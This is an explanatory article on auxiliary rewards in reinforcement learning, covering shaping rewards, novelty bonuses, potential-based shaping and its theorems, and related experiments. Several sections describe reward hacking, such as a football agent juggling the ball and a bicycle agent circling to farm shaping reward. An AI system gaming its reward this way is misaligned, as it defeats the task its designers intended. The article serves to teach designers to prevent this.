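# Auxiliary rewards in reinforcement learning: shaping, novelty bonuses and imitation of the designer

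## What is an auxiliary reward, and why add one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. An auxiliary reward is an extra reward that the designer adds only during training. The agent learns from both rewards, but the designer judges its performance by the original one. Designers usually add an auxiliary reward because many tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent trying random actions may never receive one, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

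The two main kinds of auxiliary reward are shaping rewards and novelty bonuses. Shaping rewards encode the designer's knowledge of the task, for instance by rewarding each step towards a goal. Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited or cannot yet predict, and they don't require knowing where the goal is.

### The reinforcement learning setting

At each step, an agent is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard or the angles of a robot's joints. It chooses an action, then receives a reward and a new state. The reward is a single number, often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games, and the agent starts again after each one.

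The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the effect of γ with a row of five cells. Entering the cell at one end pays 1, and entering either end finishes the episode. Take an agent in the middle cell, two moves from the reward. With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts, so both directions look worthless. With γ = 1 the direct route and a detour are both worth 1, and the agent has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9 heading straight for the goal is worth 0.9 and stepping the wrong way first is worth about 0.73, so the shortest path wins.

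The discount factor also puts a rough limit on the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards the learner takes into account. A reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value at γ = 0.9 and about 60 percent at γ = 0.99.

Many methods estimate a value function, V, which gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. V* is the value function of the best policy. An agent with good estimates of V* can act well without searching far ahead, because it only has to compare its available actions by the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Learning these estimates is slow because the estimate for the state just before a reward rises first, then the estimate for the state before that, and so on back towards the start.

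At first the agent has no information about where the rewards are or how the environment will respond, so it has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. A common rule is ε-greedy exploration. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random action otherwise. Murphy points out that this rule can produce dithering, where the agent keeps switching between courses of action. Such an agent seldom completes the long, consistent sequence of actions that some goals require.

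### Why rare rewards are hard

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. Suppose an agent must choose left or right 20 times in a row. Each choice has one correct option, any error ends the episode, and the reward is 1 for getting all 20 right and 0 otherwise.

Until the agent first succeeds, all its value estimates are zero, so it has no reason to prefer left or right, and even the greedy choices of an ε-greedy agent are random. A random episode succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. After a million episodes, the agent still has about a 39 percent chance of having earned no reward. It also learns little about the later part of the task, since the average episode ends after two choices. Each additional choice doubles the expected number of episodes needed for a success, so a task with 30 choices would take about a billion.

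In the simplest methods, which update one step at a time and keep no record of earlier episodes, the first success raises only the estimate for the 20th choice. The agent must then get the first 19 choices right by luck again before the estimate for the 19th rises.

An episode that continues must have contained no error so far, but an agent that learns only from reward cannot use this hint, because correct and wrong choices both give a reward of zero. An auxiliary reward can turn this sort of information into a number that the agent does learn from.

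### Training on one reward and judging by another

The task reward, R, defines the task, and the designer judges the trained agent by it. The literature also uses the name extrinsic reward. The auxiliary reward, F, is whatever the designer adds to it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of rewards that change during training, describes the arrangement in these terms: the agent trains on R + F, while R alone remains the measure of performance. In symbols, with E for the expected value under the agent's policy,

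- training seeks the policy with the highest E[Σ γᵗ(Rₜ + Fₜ)];
- evaluation measures E[Σ γᵗRₜ].

The policy with the highest return in training, where the auxiliary reward is included, may not have the highest return on the task itself. Suppose the exit of a maze gives a reward of 10, each step subtracts 0.5, and there is no discounting. The designer knows of a corridor that reaches the exit in 10 steps, for a task return of 5, but has overlooked a shortcut that takes 6 steps, for a task return of 7. To guide the agent, the designer places five markers in the corridor and adds a reward of 1 the first time the agent passes each. The corridor's return in training is now 10, while the shortcut's is still 7. A perfectly trained agent therefore takes the corridor and gets a task return of 5 instead of 7.

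The same example shows why a training curve for R + F is poor evidence of progress. The curve can rise because the agent collects more of F, even if it gets no better at the task.

Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding F to R from replacing R altogether, as happens when a designer trains a model of human preferences and uses its scores as the reward. After replacement, the training signal has no separate R to pull the agent back towards the task.

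### Two kinds of knowledge, two kinds of reward

The calls of "warmer" and "colder" in the children's game of finding a hidden object are an everyday example of a shaping reward. The caller knows where the object is and uses that knowledge to give the searcher a signal at every step. Murphy describes reward shaping in general as adding prior knowledge about what good states look like.

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent explores like a small child in a new kitchen, who opens every drawer, loses interest in each once its contents are familiar, and eventually finds the biscuits without being told where to look. Novelty bonuses are one kind of intrinsic reward, meaning a reward that comes from the agent's own experience or learning and does not depend on success at the task. Novelty bonuses typically shrink as states become familiar, as Bahrpeyma notes,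 so in principle the agent ends up learning from R almost alone. A shaping reward, by contrast, stays in place until the designer removes it.

Both kinds make the 20-choice task much easier. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every correct choice. Half of all random episodes then earn some reward. An agent that remembers which options were rewarded, and tries the other option after a failure, makes at most one mistake per choice, so it completes the task after at most 20 failed episodes. That is far fewer than it would need without the extra reward, but the designer has to be able to recognise the correct choice at every point. A designer who can do that for a real task may have little need for a learning agent, and one who only believes that the choices are correct may be rewarding the wrong ones.

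A novelty bonus achieves nearly the same here without that knowledge. Each correct choice leads to a position the agent has never seen, while a wrong one leads to the end of the episode, which soon becomes familiar. This example favors the method, though, because the only new things to find are on the way to the goal. Few real environments are like this.

### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything that resembled one, at first just a look at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was striking the ball hard. In reinforcement learning terms, they had solved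 a sparse-reward problem with a shaping reward. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, regards the episode as a moment of discovery for Skinner, who had written about the principle but had never applied it by hand.

The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, according to Peterson's earlier essay *The World's First Look at Shaping*. Skinner's article compares the trainer to a sculptor working a lump of clay and explains how to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer rewards any movement at first, then only turning towards the cupboard, then only moving nearer, and finally only movements that bring the nose close to the handle. Skinner estimated that even a beginner could do this in five minutes. Peterson suspects that Skinner had never tried it on a dog. When a magazine writer brought him a Dalmatian and asked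 him to teach it to run up a wall, Skinner did so in twenty minutes.

Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s. In *Robot shaping*, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots to perform a behaviour chosen in advance. They got the best results when both the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of that behaviour. The two later wrote a book about this work. In a review of the book, *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi remarks that they borrowed the vocabulary of "reinforcement" from Skinner along with "shaping".

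The meaning of "shaping" then narrowed. Some researchers used it for a series of easier tasks leading up to the hard one. By 2002, *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong, described it as an artificial increment, positive or negative, added to the task's own rewards, which is what "shaping reward" means here. Skinner stopped rewarding each approximation as soon as the animal had mastered it, but many shaping rewards are given for the same thing throughout training.

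The purpose also changed. Skinner wanted the dog to go to the cupboard handle, and the roboticists likewise chose the target behaviour before training began. Their training succeeded completely if the learner did exactly what the trainer had in mind. When a task has its own reward, the trainer's idea of how to proceed is only a means of earning that reward, and there may be a better one.

### How an auxiliary reward can go wrong

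An auxiliary reward can change the behavior an agent ends up learning. Skinner described a human version of this problem, in which a busy mother answers her child only when it raises its voice. As she gets used to each new level, she responds only to something louder, and so unintentionally trains the child to be annoying. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent earns extra reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again indefinitely, instead of trying to win.

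The football agent is an example of reward hacking, which means collecting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In imitation of the designer, the agent completes the task, but it uses the method that the auxiliary reward describes even though another would score better on the task reward. This is what happened in the maze with the markers.

Imitation is probably the harder of the two to notice. A designer can tell that something is wrong when an agent juggles the ball for an hour, but an agent that walks down the expected corridor looks successful because the designer has no better route in mind. One form of shaping reward provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but designers often use rewards that do not have this form.

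The other danger is that the auxiliary reward doesn't harm the final behaviour but doesn't speed up learning either. How much it helps depends heavily on where the agent receives it. In the 20-choice task, a single auxiliary reward after the tenth correct choice cuts the search from a million episodes to roughly two thousand: about a thousand to find the auxiliary reward, and another thousand to find the task reward once the agent has mastered the first ten choices. If the same auxiliary reward comes after the 19th choice instead, the agent needs more than half a million episodes to find it.

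Novelty bonuses have a different problem. Suppose a wrong choice led into a large building full of rooms instead of ending the episode. The agent would get a bonus for each room it had not seen, and it could spend most of its training exploring the building. Its R + F would still look good. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical agent trained on R alone could show whether the bonus had helped.

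## When does a shaping reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely stay upright is unlikely to reach a distant goal by luck, so they added a shaping reward for driving towards it, but no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

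The bicycle's shaping reward looked sensible but changed which policies were optimal. The case became the standard warning about shaping rewards and prompted a theorem about which ones are safe. A shaping reward is safe in this sense if it has policy invariance, meaning that adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Any policy that is optimal for R + F is then also optimal for R.

### A loop that pays

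Two states are enough to reproduce the circling. Call them far and near, with the goal just beyond near. Moving from far to near pays an auxiliary reward of 0.1, and moving back costs nothing. Moving from near to the goal pays the task reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that starts at far can shuttle between the two states for ever or go straight to the goal:

- looping returns 0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ²);
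- going to the goal returns 0.1 + γ.

With γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 5.03 and the goal only 1.09, so the best policy under R + F never finishes the task. With γ = 0.9, looping is worth 0.53 and the goal 1.0, so the best policy finishes the task, as the designer intended. The best policy changes at about γ = 0.951.

A designer with a sparse task has good reason to raise the discount factor, but this also makes the loop more valuable. Shrinking the auxiliary reward helps, though reaching the goal is worth more than looping only when that reward is below about 0.02 at γ = 0.99, or about 0.002 at γ = 0.999. In a real task, the designer would need to know about every loop to work out such a limit.

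Without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop with a positive net reward. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a short row of states. Every move has a reward of −1, each move towards the goal adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one step back therefore gives a net reward of 1. An agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than it would get from reaching the goal, however large the goal reward is.

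### Rewarding the change in potential

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this when later rewards count for less. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

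F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it on the way down, so walking in a circle gives it no net shaping reward. Their theorem is that if F has this form, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. This holds for any choice of potentials, including bad guesses.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards it collects, each discounted by the time it arrives, add up to

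[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, in the next bracket, with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because it collapses to its ends. After N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, which leaves

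return on R + F = return on R − Φ(s₀).

The agent is in s₀ before it acts, so its actions can't affect Φ(s₀). Subtracting Φ(s₀) from every policy's return therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The equation holds for every possible sequence of states, so it also holds on average when the environment is partly random.

This argument proves slightly more than the theorem, since the gap between any two policies stays the same, not only their order. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. For example, a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best on R + F also falls 0.05 short on R. This is useful because trained agents seldom reach the exact optimum.

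In the two-state example, let Φ(far) = 0, Φ(near) = 0.1 and Φ(goal) = 0, with γ = 0.99. Moving to near now earns a reward of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Moving back gives −0.1, which is worth −0.099 once discounted by one step. Each loop from far therefore sums to zero, and so does looping for ever. Going to the goal earns 0.099 and then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, for a return of 0.099 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.99, the same as without the shaping reward.

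The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but the cancellation fails without it. With F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and a larger potential, Φ(near) = 3, the agent gains 3 on the way to near and loses 3 on the way back, but the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 2.97. The agent therefore gains 0.03 per loop. Repeating the loop forever is worth about 1.51, compared with 1.02 for going to the goal, so the agent circles again.

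The theorem also addresses imitation of the designer, at least in principle. In the maze with the markers, the shaping reward made the known corridor look better than the overlooked shortcut. Suppose the designer instead lets the potential rise by 1 at each of the five markers and gives the exit a potential of zero. The agent gains 5 along the corridor and loses 5 as it leaves, so the corridor is worth 5 again and the shortcut 7. A perfectly trained agent therefore takes the shortcut. The theorem does not cover exploration, so it does not guarantee that a real agent will ever try the shortcut.

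### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse result that, for every additive reward F that is not potential-based, there is at least one environment in which adding F makes a suboptimal policy look best. They therefore called the potential-based form necessary for policy invariance when the designer assumes nothing more about the environment. People often overstate this result, since F may do no harm in the designer's actual environment.

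No potential function that is zero at the goal can produce the flat reward of 0.1, yet adding this reward left the best behaviour unchanged when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, the best behaviour under the same reward no longer completed the task.

Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the proofs of necessity rely on hand-built environments in which a reward of the wrong form changes the learned policy. If the designer knows how the environment responds to each action, other rewards can also leave the best behaviour unchanged. The simplest example is a shaping reward F with the same expected value whatever the agent does.

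Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, proved that any non-trivial environment has shaping rewards outside the potential-based family that leave the best behaviour unchanged. The potential-based form makes the total shaping reward independent of the agent's choices, but policy invariance only requires that the best actions stay best and the others stay worse. A bonus for taking the maze's shortcut would meet this requirement because it increases the reward for the best route. To choose such a bonus on purpose, though, the designer must already know which route is best.

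People who need a learning agent usually know little about its environment, so a potential function is the safe choice for them.

### A first guess about values

If shaping rewards cancel out over time, it may seem odd that they can affect learning at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an explanation for a large class of learning methods. These methods keep a table of Q-values. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In Q-learning, the best-known of them, each step moves Q(s, a) a little way towards a target:

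r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′),

where r is the reward just received. The size of the move is proportional to the error, the target minus the current estimate.

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. If both have the same experience, the shaped learner's temporal-difference error at the first step includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the shaping reward. The other learner's error includes the same terms because its estimates for s′ and s start higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). Both learners therefore change their Q-values by the same amount at the first step and, by induction, at every later one.

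The two learners' tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy exploration, depend only on how the actions' values compare. Under these rules the learners behave identically, so Wiewiora recommended that designers with a table of states skip the shaping reward and set the starting values instead.

A potential function can be seen as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. A poor guess slows learning. *Reward shaping*, an online textbook chapter, reverses the potentials on a small grid in one test, so that the agent is rewarded for moving away from the goal. The agent still ends up close to the best policy, but it takes much longer to get there.

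The equivalence holds only if the potentials stay fixed during training and the agent stores a separate value for each state. When states are continuous, such as the angles of a robot's joints, the agent has to approximate the values, for instance with a neural network. Setting a network's initial output to an arbitrary function is harder than filling in a table, but adding a shaping reward is as easy as before. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful in that case but left the question open.

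### When an episode ends

In practice, episodes end, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer shrinks to zero. It depends on the final state, which the agent's actions help determine. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, reaching the first is worth 100 + 10γ in training, and reaching the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though the shaping reward has exactly the form in the theorem.

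The problem is solved by giving the final state a potential of zero and applying the formula as usual. The shaping reward on the last move then takes away whatever the agent gained by reaching a high potential, or makes up for whatever it lost by falling to a low one. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum.

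Requiring the potential to be zero when an episode ends can seem counterintuitive to a designer, because a natural potential, such as one that rises as the distance to the goal falls, is highest at the goal. If episodes can end in only one way and there is no discounting, Grześ showed that giving every goal state the same constant potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If episodes can end in several different ways, a natural potential can change which ending the agent prefers.

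Experimenters often end an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. By Grześ's analysis, the potential must be zero at this kind of ending too. If it isn't, an agent can gain reward by waiting in a high-potential state until time runs out. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed. Many designers would prefer to improve Φ as the agent learns, for example by using the agent's value estimates. Some researchers believed that Φ then had to converge before the agent could.

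Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that they don't. What matters is which version of the potential enters the formula. If the agent arrives in s at time t and in s′ at time t′, the shaping reward must be

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward must subtract the potential that the state had when the agent arrived. The sum then telescopes as before. Suppose the agent enters the state "near" while its potential is 0.1 and collects the reward, but an update lowers that potential to zero before the agent leaves. If the program subtracts the new value, the agent loses nothing on leaving, as in the original loop, when it should lose 0.1.

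Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one version, they drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered a cell. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher far from the goal, which encouraged the agent to walk the wrong way. The potentials kept changing throughout training in both versions. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. These agents were not equivalent to learners with adjusted starting values, because starting values can't account for later changes in the potential.

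When several agents share an environment, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, but if there are several, it can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents can take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, for a reward of 10 if their choices match and a loss of 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the pairs played the best combination less than ten percent of the time. With random potentials, which contain no useful knowledge, they did so more often because they explored differently.

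Many modern methods make correct pairing harder because they store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, out of order. Suppose the agent visits near twice, once when its potential is 0.1 and once when it is zero, and the program stores the shaping rewards as the agent receives them. The entry and exit rewards cancel within each visit. But a learner that combines the entry from the first visit with the exit from the second will calculate a net gain from a loop that never happened. Recomputing the rewards from the current potential would remove this mismatch, but the agent's value estimates would still partly reflect older potentials. Bahrpeyma finds that existing theory gives little guidance on how changing shaping rewards interact with stored experience and neural networks. For now, an experimenter who combines all three should probably test whether policy invariance holds.

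### Turning advice into potentials

Even a fixed potential function can be hard to write down. It rates states, while people often have advice about actions, such as pushing the cart right when the pole leans right. Potentials can be extended to pairs of a state and an action, but translating advice into potentials still isn't easy. If an expert gives the recommended action a potential of 1 in two successive states, the difference between the two potentials is zero without discounting, so the agent gets no extra reward for following the advice.

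Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed to let the agent learn the potentials. The expert supplies any reward A(s, a) for following the advice. Alongside its ordinary values, the agent learns a second set of values Φ(s, a) from the negative of that reward. Once learning has settled, these satisfy on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

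where a′ is the next action. Rearranged, this becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is a potential-based shaping reward and the right side is the expert's original advice.

The first results came from a grid of 20 by 20 cells with the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice was a reward for every move right or down. Moves left and up carried no penalty, so, as with the bicycle, an agent could collect reward by going in a loop. Agents that received the advice as a plain reward got worse over time as they discovered the loop. Agents that used the learned potentials reached the goal and learned much faster than agents without advice.

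If the shaping reward eventually equals the raw advice on average, however, it is hard to see how the method could be safe for every kind of advice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the 2015 proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). When potentials depend on actions, shaping shifts the value of each action by a different amount, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions, or it may choose the wrong one. The 2015 proof used the initial potentials for this correction, and since these were zero, no correction seemed necessary. But the shift at each moment equals the current potential, so the original equation holds only for the first step.

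The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not have shown the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid and rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potentials back fixed this.

But with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice steadily lowers Φ. The correction uses the latest, lowest values of Φ, whereas the agent's estimates still reflect rewards computed from earlier, higher values. The correction therefore takes away more than the shaping had added, and the recommended moves look worse than they are.

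### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with a simpler one, policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. It leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, learns Φ from the advice as before, and combines the two when it picks an action, by choosing the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign is there because Φ accumulates the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent acts on the task reward alone.

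PIES found the shortest route on the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice, it sped up learning on the large grid and in balancing a pole on a moving cart. These results somewhat overstate how well PIES works, because the experimenters chose how quickly to fade out the advice based on its quality. On the small grid, they faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed this way in advance.

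PIES also differs from potential-based shaping in how its guarantee works. A potential-based reward can stay in place throughout training, while PIES is safe because its influence ends, and the agent needs enough training afterwards to unlearn anything misleading. This may be a disadvantage in tasks where the agent depends on auxiliary rewards to find any task reward at all. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, Forbes and colleagues found that neither PIES nor the potential-based conversions they tried outperformed a plain novelty bonus with no guarantee.

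## When does shaping speed up learning, and when does it slow it down?

Adding a potential-based reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but the theorem that proves this puts no limit on how long an agent takes to find one. That time depends largely on what the agent does early in training, when it has little besides the shaping reward to learn from.

### Even an ideal potential can fail

The natural candidate for the best potential Φ is V*, the value function of the best policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, showed that with Φ = V* the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in every state and negative for every other action. In the 20-choice task without discounting, V* is 1 at every choice, so a correct choice gives 0 and a wrong one gives −1, which lets the agent recognise each mistake as it happens.

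Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that using V* as the potential helps only if the agent's initial Q-values suit it. They tested this with a Q-learning agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid. When all its Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Starting them at a slightly pessimistic value, 0.01 from zero, solved that problem.

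The first update explains the difference. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the target for the first action is R + F + γQ₀, so the estimate for that action rises only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

An ε-greedy agent mostly repeats an action when its estimate rises and tries others when it falls. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, a reward must exceed 0.05 to raise an action's estimate. Even the best action gives 0, so its estimate falls and the agent has to try every other action, perhaps several times. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05. Near the start of the route, a step in the wrong direction gives about −0.009, which is above the threshold, so its estimate rises and the agent repeats the mistake.

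Shaping with V* can also make rewards noisier. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a market game between a broker and a trader that has an exact solution, so the true V* could be used as a potential. The learner was PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. Over five pairs of runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and it helped in only three of the pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain. The standard deviation of the reward per step rose by about 75 percent, probably because the random movement of the market also changes the value of the next state on any single step, whereas the result of Zou and colleagues concerns expected rewards.

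### Adding a constant to the potential

Because a neural network's starting values are hard to set, Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant c to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. The order of these states stays the same, so the potential still encodes the same preferences among them. But the shaping reward on an ordinary step changes by γc − c. If the task gives a reward r on each ordinary step, the right constant is

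c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀.

Both r and Q₀ then drop out of the condition above, and an estimate rises exactly when the original shaping reward is positive.

Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and initial values gives another way to see this. The shifted learner behaves as if its Q-values had started at r/(1 − γ) + Φ(s), so this is its estimate for any untried action. The first term is the return from receiving r forever without reaching the goal, and the second is the designer's guess about the state.

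Müller and Kudenko tested the formula on a grid with a potential that rose as the agent got closer to the goal. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with several shifts. When the task gave a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value. When the task gave −1 on every step, again only the calculated shift worked, but the agent learned quickly in some runs and not at all in others. With Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, this shift lowers the potential by 20 everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it stays at zero. Ending an episode therefore gives a large positive shaping reward, even if the agent only ran out of time. Some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had been cut off.

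The other two tests used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. In Cart Pole, the agent receives 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, so the formula shifts the shaped reward down by about 1 per step. Shaping based on the pole's angle beat training without shaping when the shift was downward or zero, and failed almost completely when it was upward. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent receives −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, and the formula shifts the reward up by about 1. This shift gave the best results, and the only other setting that solved the task reliably was no shift. In Cart Pole, the exact size of the shift hardly mattered, so these tests support the direction of the correction more strongly than the precise formula.

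### Scale and step size

Shifting the potential does not correct its scale. Because the potential must be zero when the episode ends, the step into the goal gives the goal reward minus the potential of the state before it. Suppose the goal reward is 1 and the neighbouring state has a potential of 3. The agent's first success then gives a reward of −2, which lowers the estimated value of the action that achieved it. The best policy does not change, but the agent has to learn it despite this misleading first update. If Q-values start at zero and ordinary steps give no task reward, the potential should stay between 0 and 1.

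On long routes, discounting can make the shaping reward negative even when the agent moves forward. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 250 steps, with γ = 0.99. Each step adds 0.004 to the potential, but discounting subtracts one percent of the next state's potential from the shaping reward. After about the hundredth step, moving forward gives a negative shaping reward, and actions the agent has not tried look better than the correct one. Müller and Kudenko avoided this in their experiments by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the sign of the shaping reward depends only on the size of the rise.

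Shaping can also worsen the results of an algorithm that can learn the task without it. *RECREG* (2026) reports that in a safety task on a grid, an automatically generated potential made one algorithm settle on a suboptimal policy and another retreat to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

### How much of the environment the agent must search

Most theory about shaping concerns policy invariance, but in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked how much experience good shaping can save. They found that it saves experience by letting the agent ignore parts of the environment. For example, in a maze with the start in the middle and the goal on the right, an agent with no guidance has to explore both halves, but a designer who knows roughly where the goal is can shape the reward so that the agent doesn't have to explore the left half.

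They proved this for a modified version of UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus makes the algorithm overestimate values so that it doesn't stop trying a good action too early. The designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function V* and a number β such that V*(s) is at most βṼ(s) in every state. The modified algorithm caps its value estimates at βṼ and makes the bonuses proportional to Ṽ.

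Suppose the best route from a fork is worth 1, and the designer's guess for the left branch is 0.4. With β = 1.5, the cap is 0.6, which is below 1, so after a limited number of visits the agent stops visiting the left branch and every state it can reach only through that branch. With a vaguer guess, β = 3, the cap is 1.2, which is too high to rule out the left branch.

The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total return the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the number of states the guess can't rule out. Halving that number lowers the term by about 29 percent, and cutting it by 99 percent lowers the term by 90 percent.

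In simulations, shaping helped much more in a maze with a useless second corridor than in one with a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in the guess used for shaping made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

This algorithm uses the designer's knowledge in caps and bonuses, and does not add a shaping reward to R. The theorem therefore shows how much such knowledge can help, but does not guarantee the same benefit from R + F. The proof also assumes that the caps are high enough, because a cap below the true value could rule out the best route.

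### Distance rewards for a robot arm

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and to lift a box to a target in the air. The reward was −1 on each step until the object was close enough to the target, and 0 once it was. They compared DDPG, a deep learning method for continuous movements, with and without hindsight experience replay (HER). HER stores each attempt a second time as if the target had been where the object ended up, so even a failed attempt gives DDPG an example of reaching a target.

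With the plain success signal, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks, while DDPG with HER solved all of them almost perfectly. The experimenters then replaced the signal with rewards based on the object's distance from the target. Some versions rewarded reducing the distance, and others penalised the distance that remained. With these rewards, both learners failed on every task. Rescaling the reward, clipping large distances and encouraging the gripper to approach the object didn't help.

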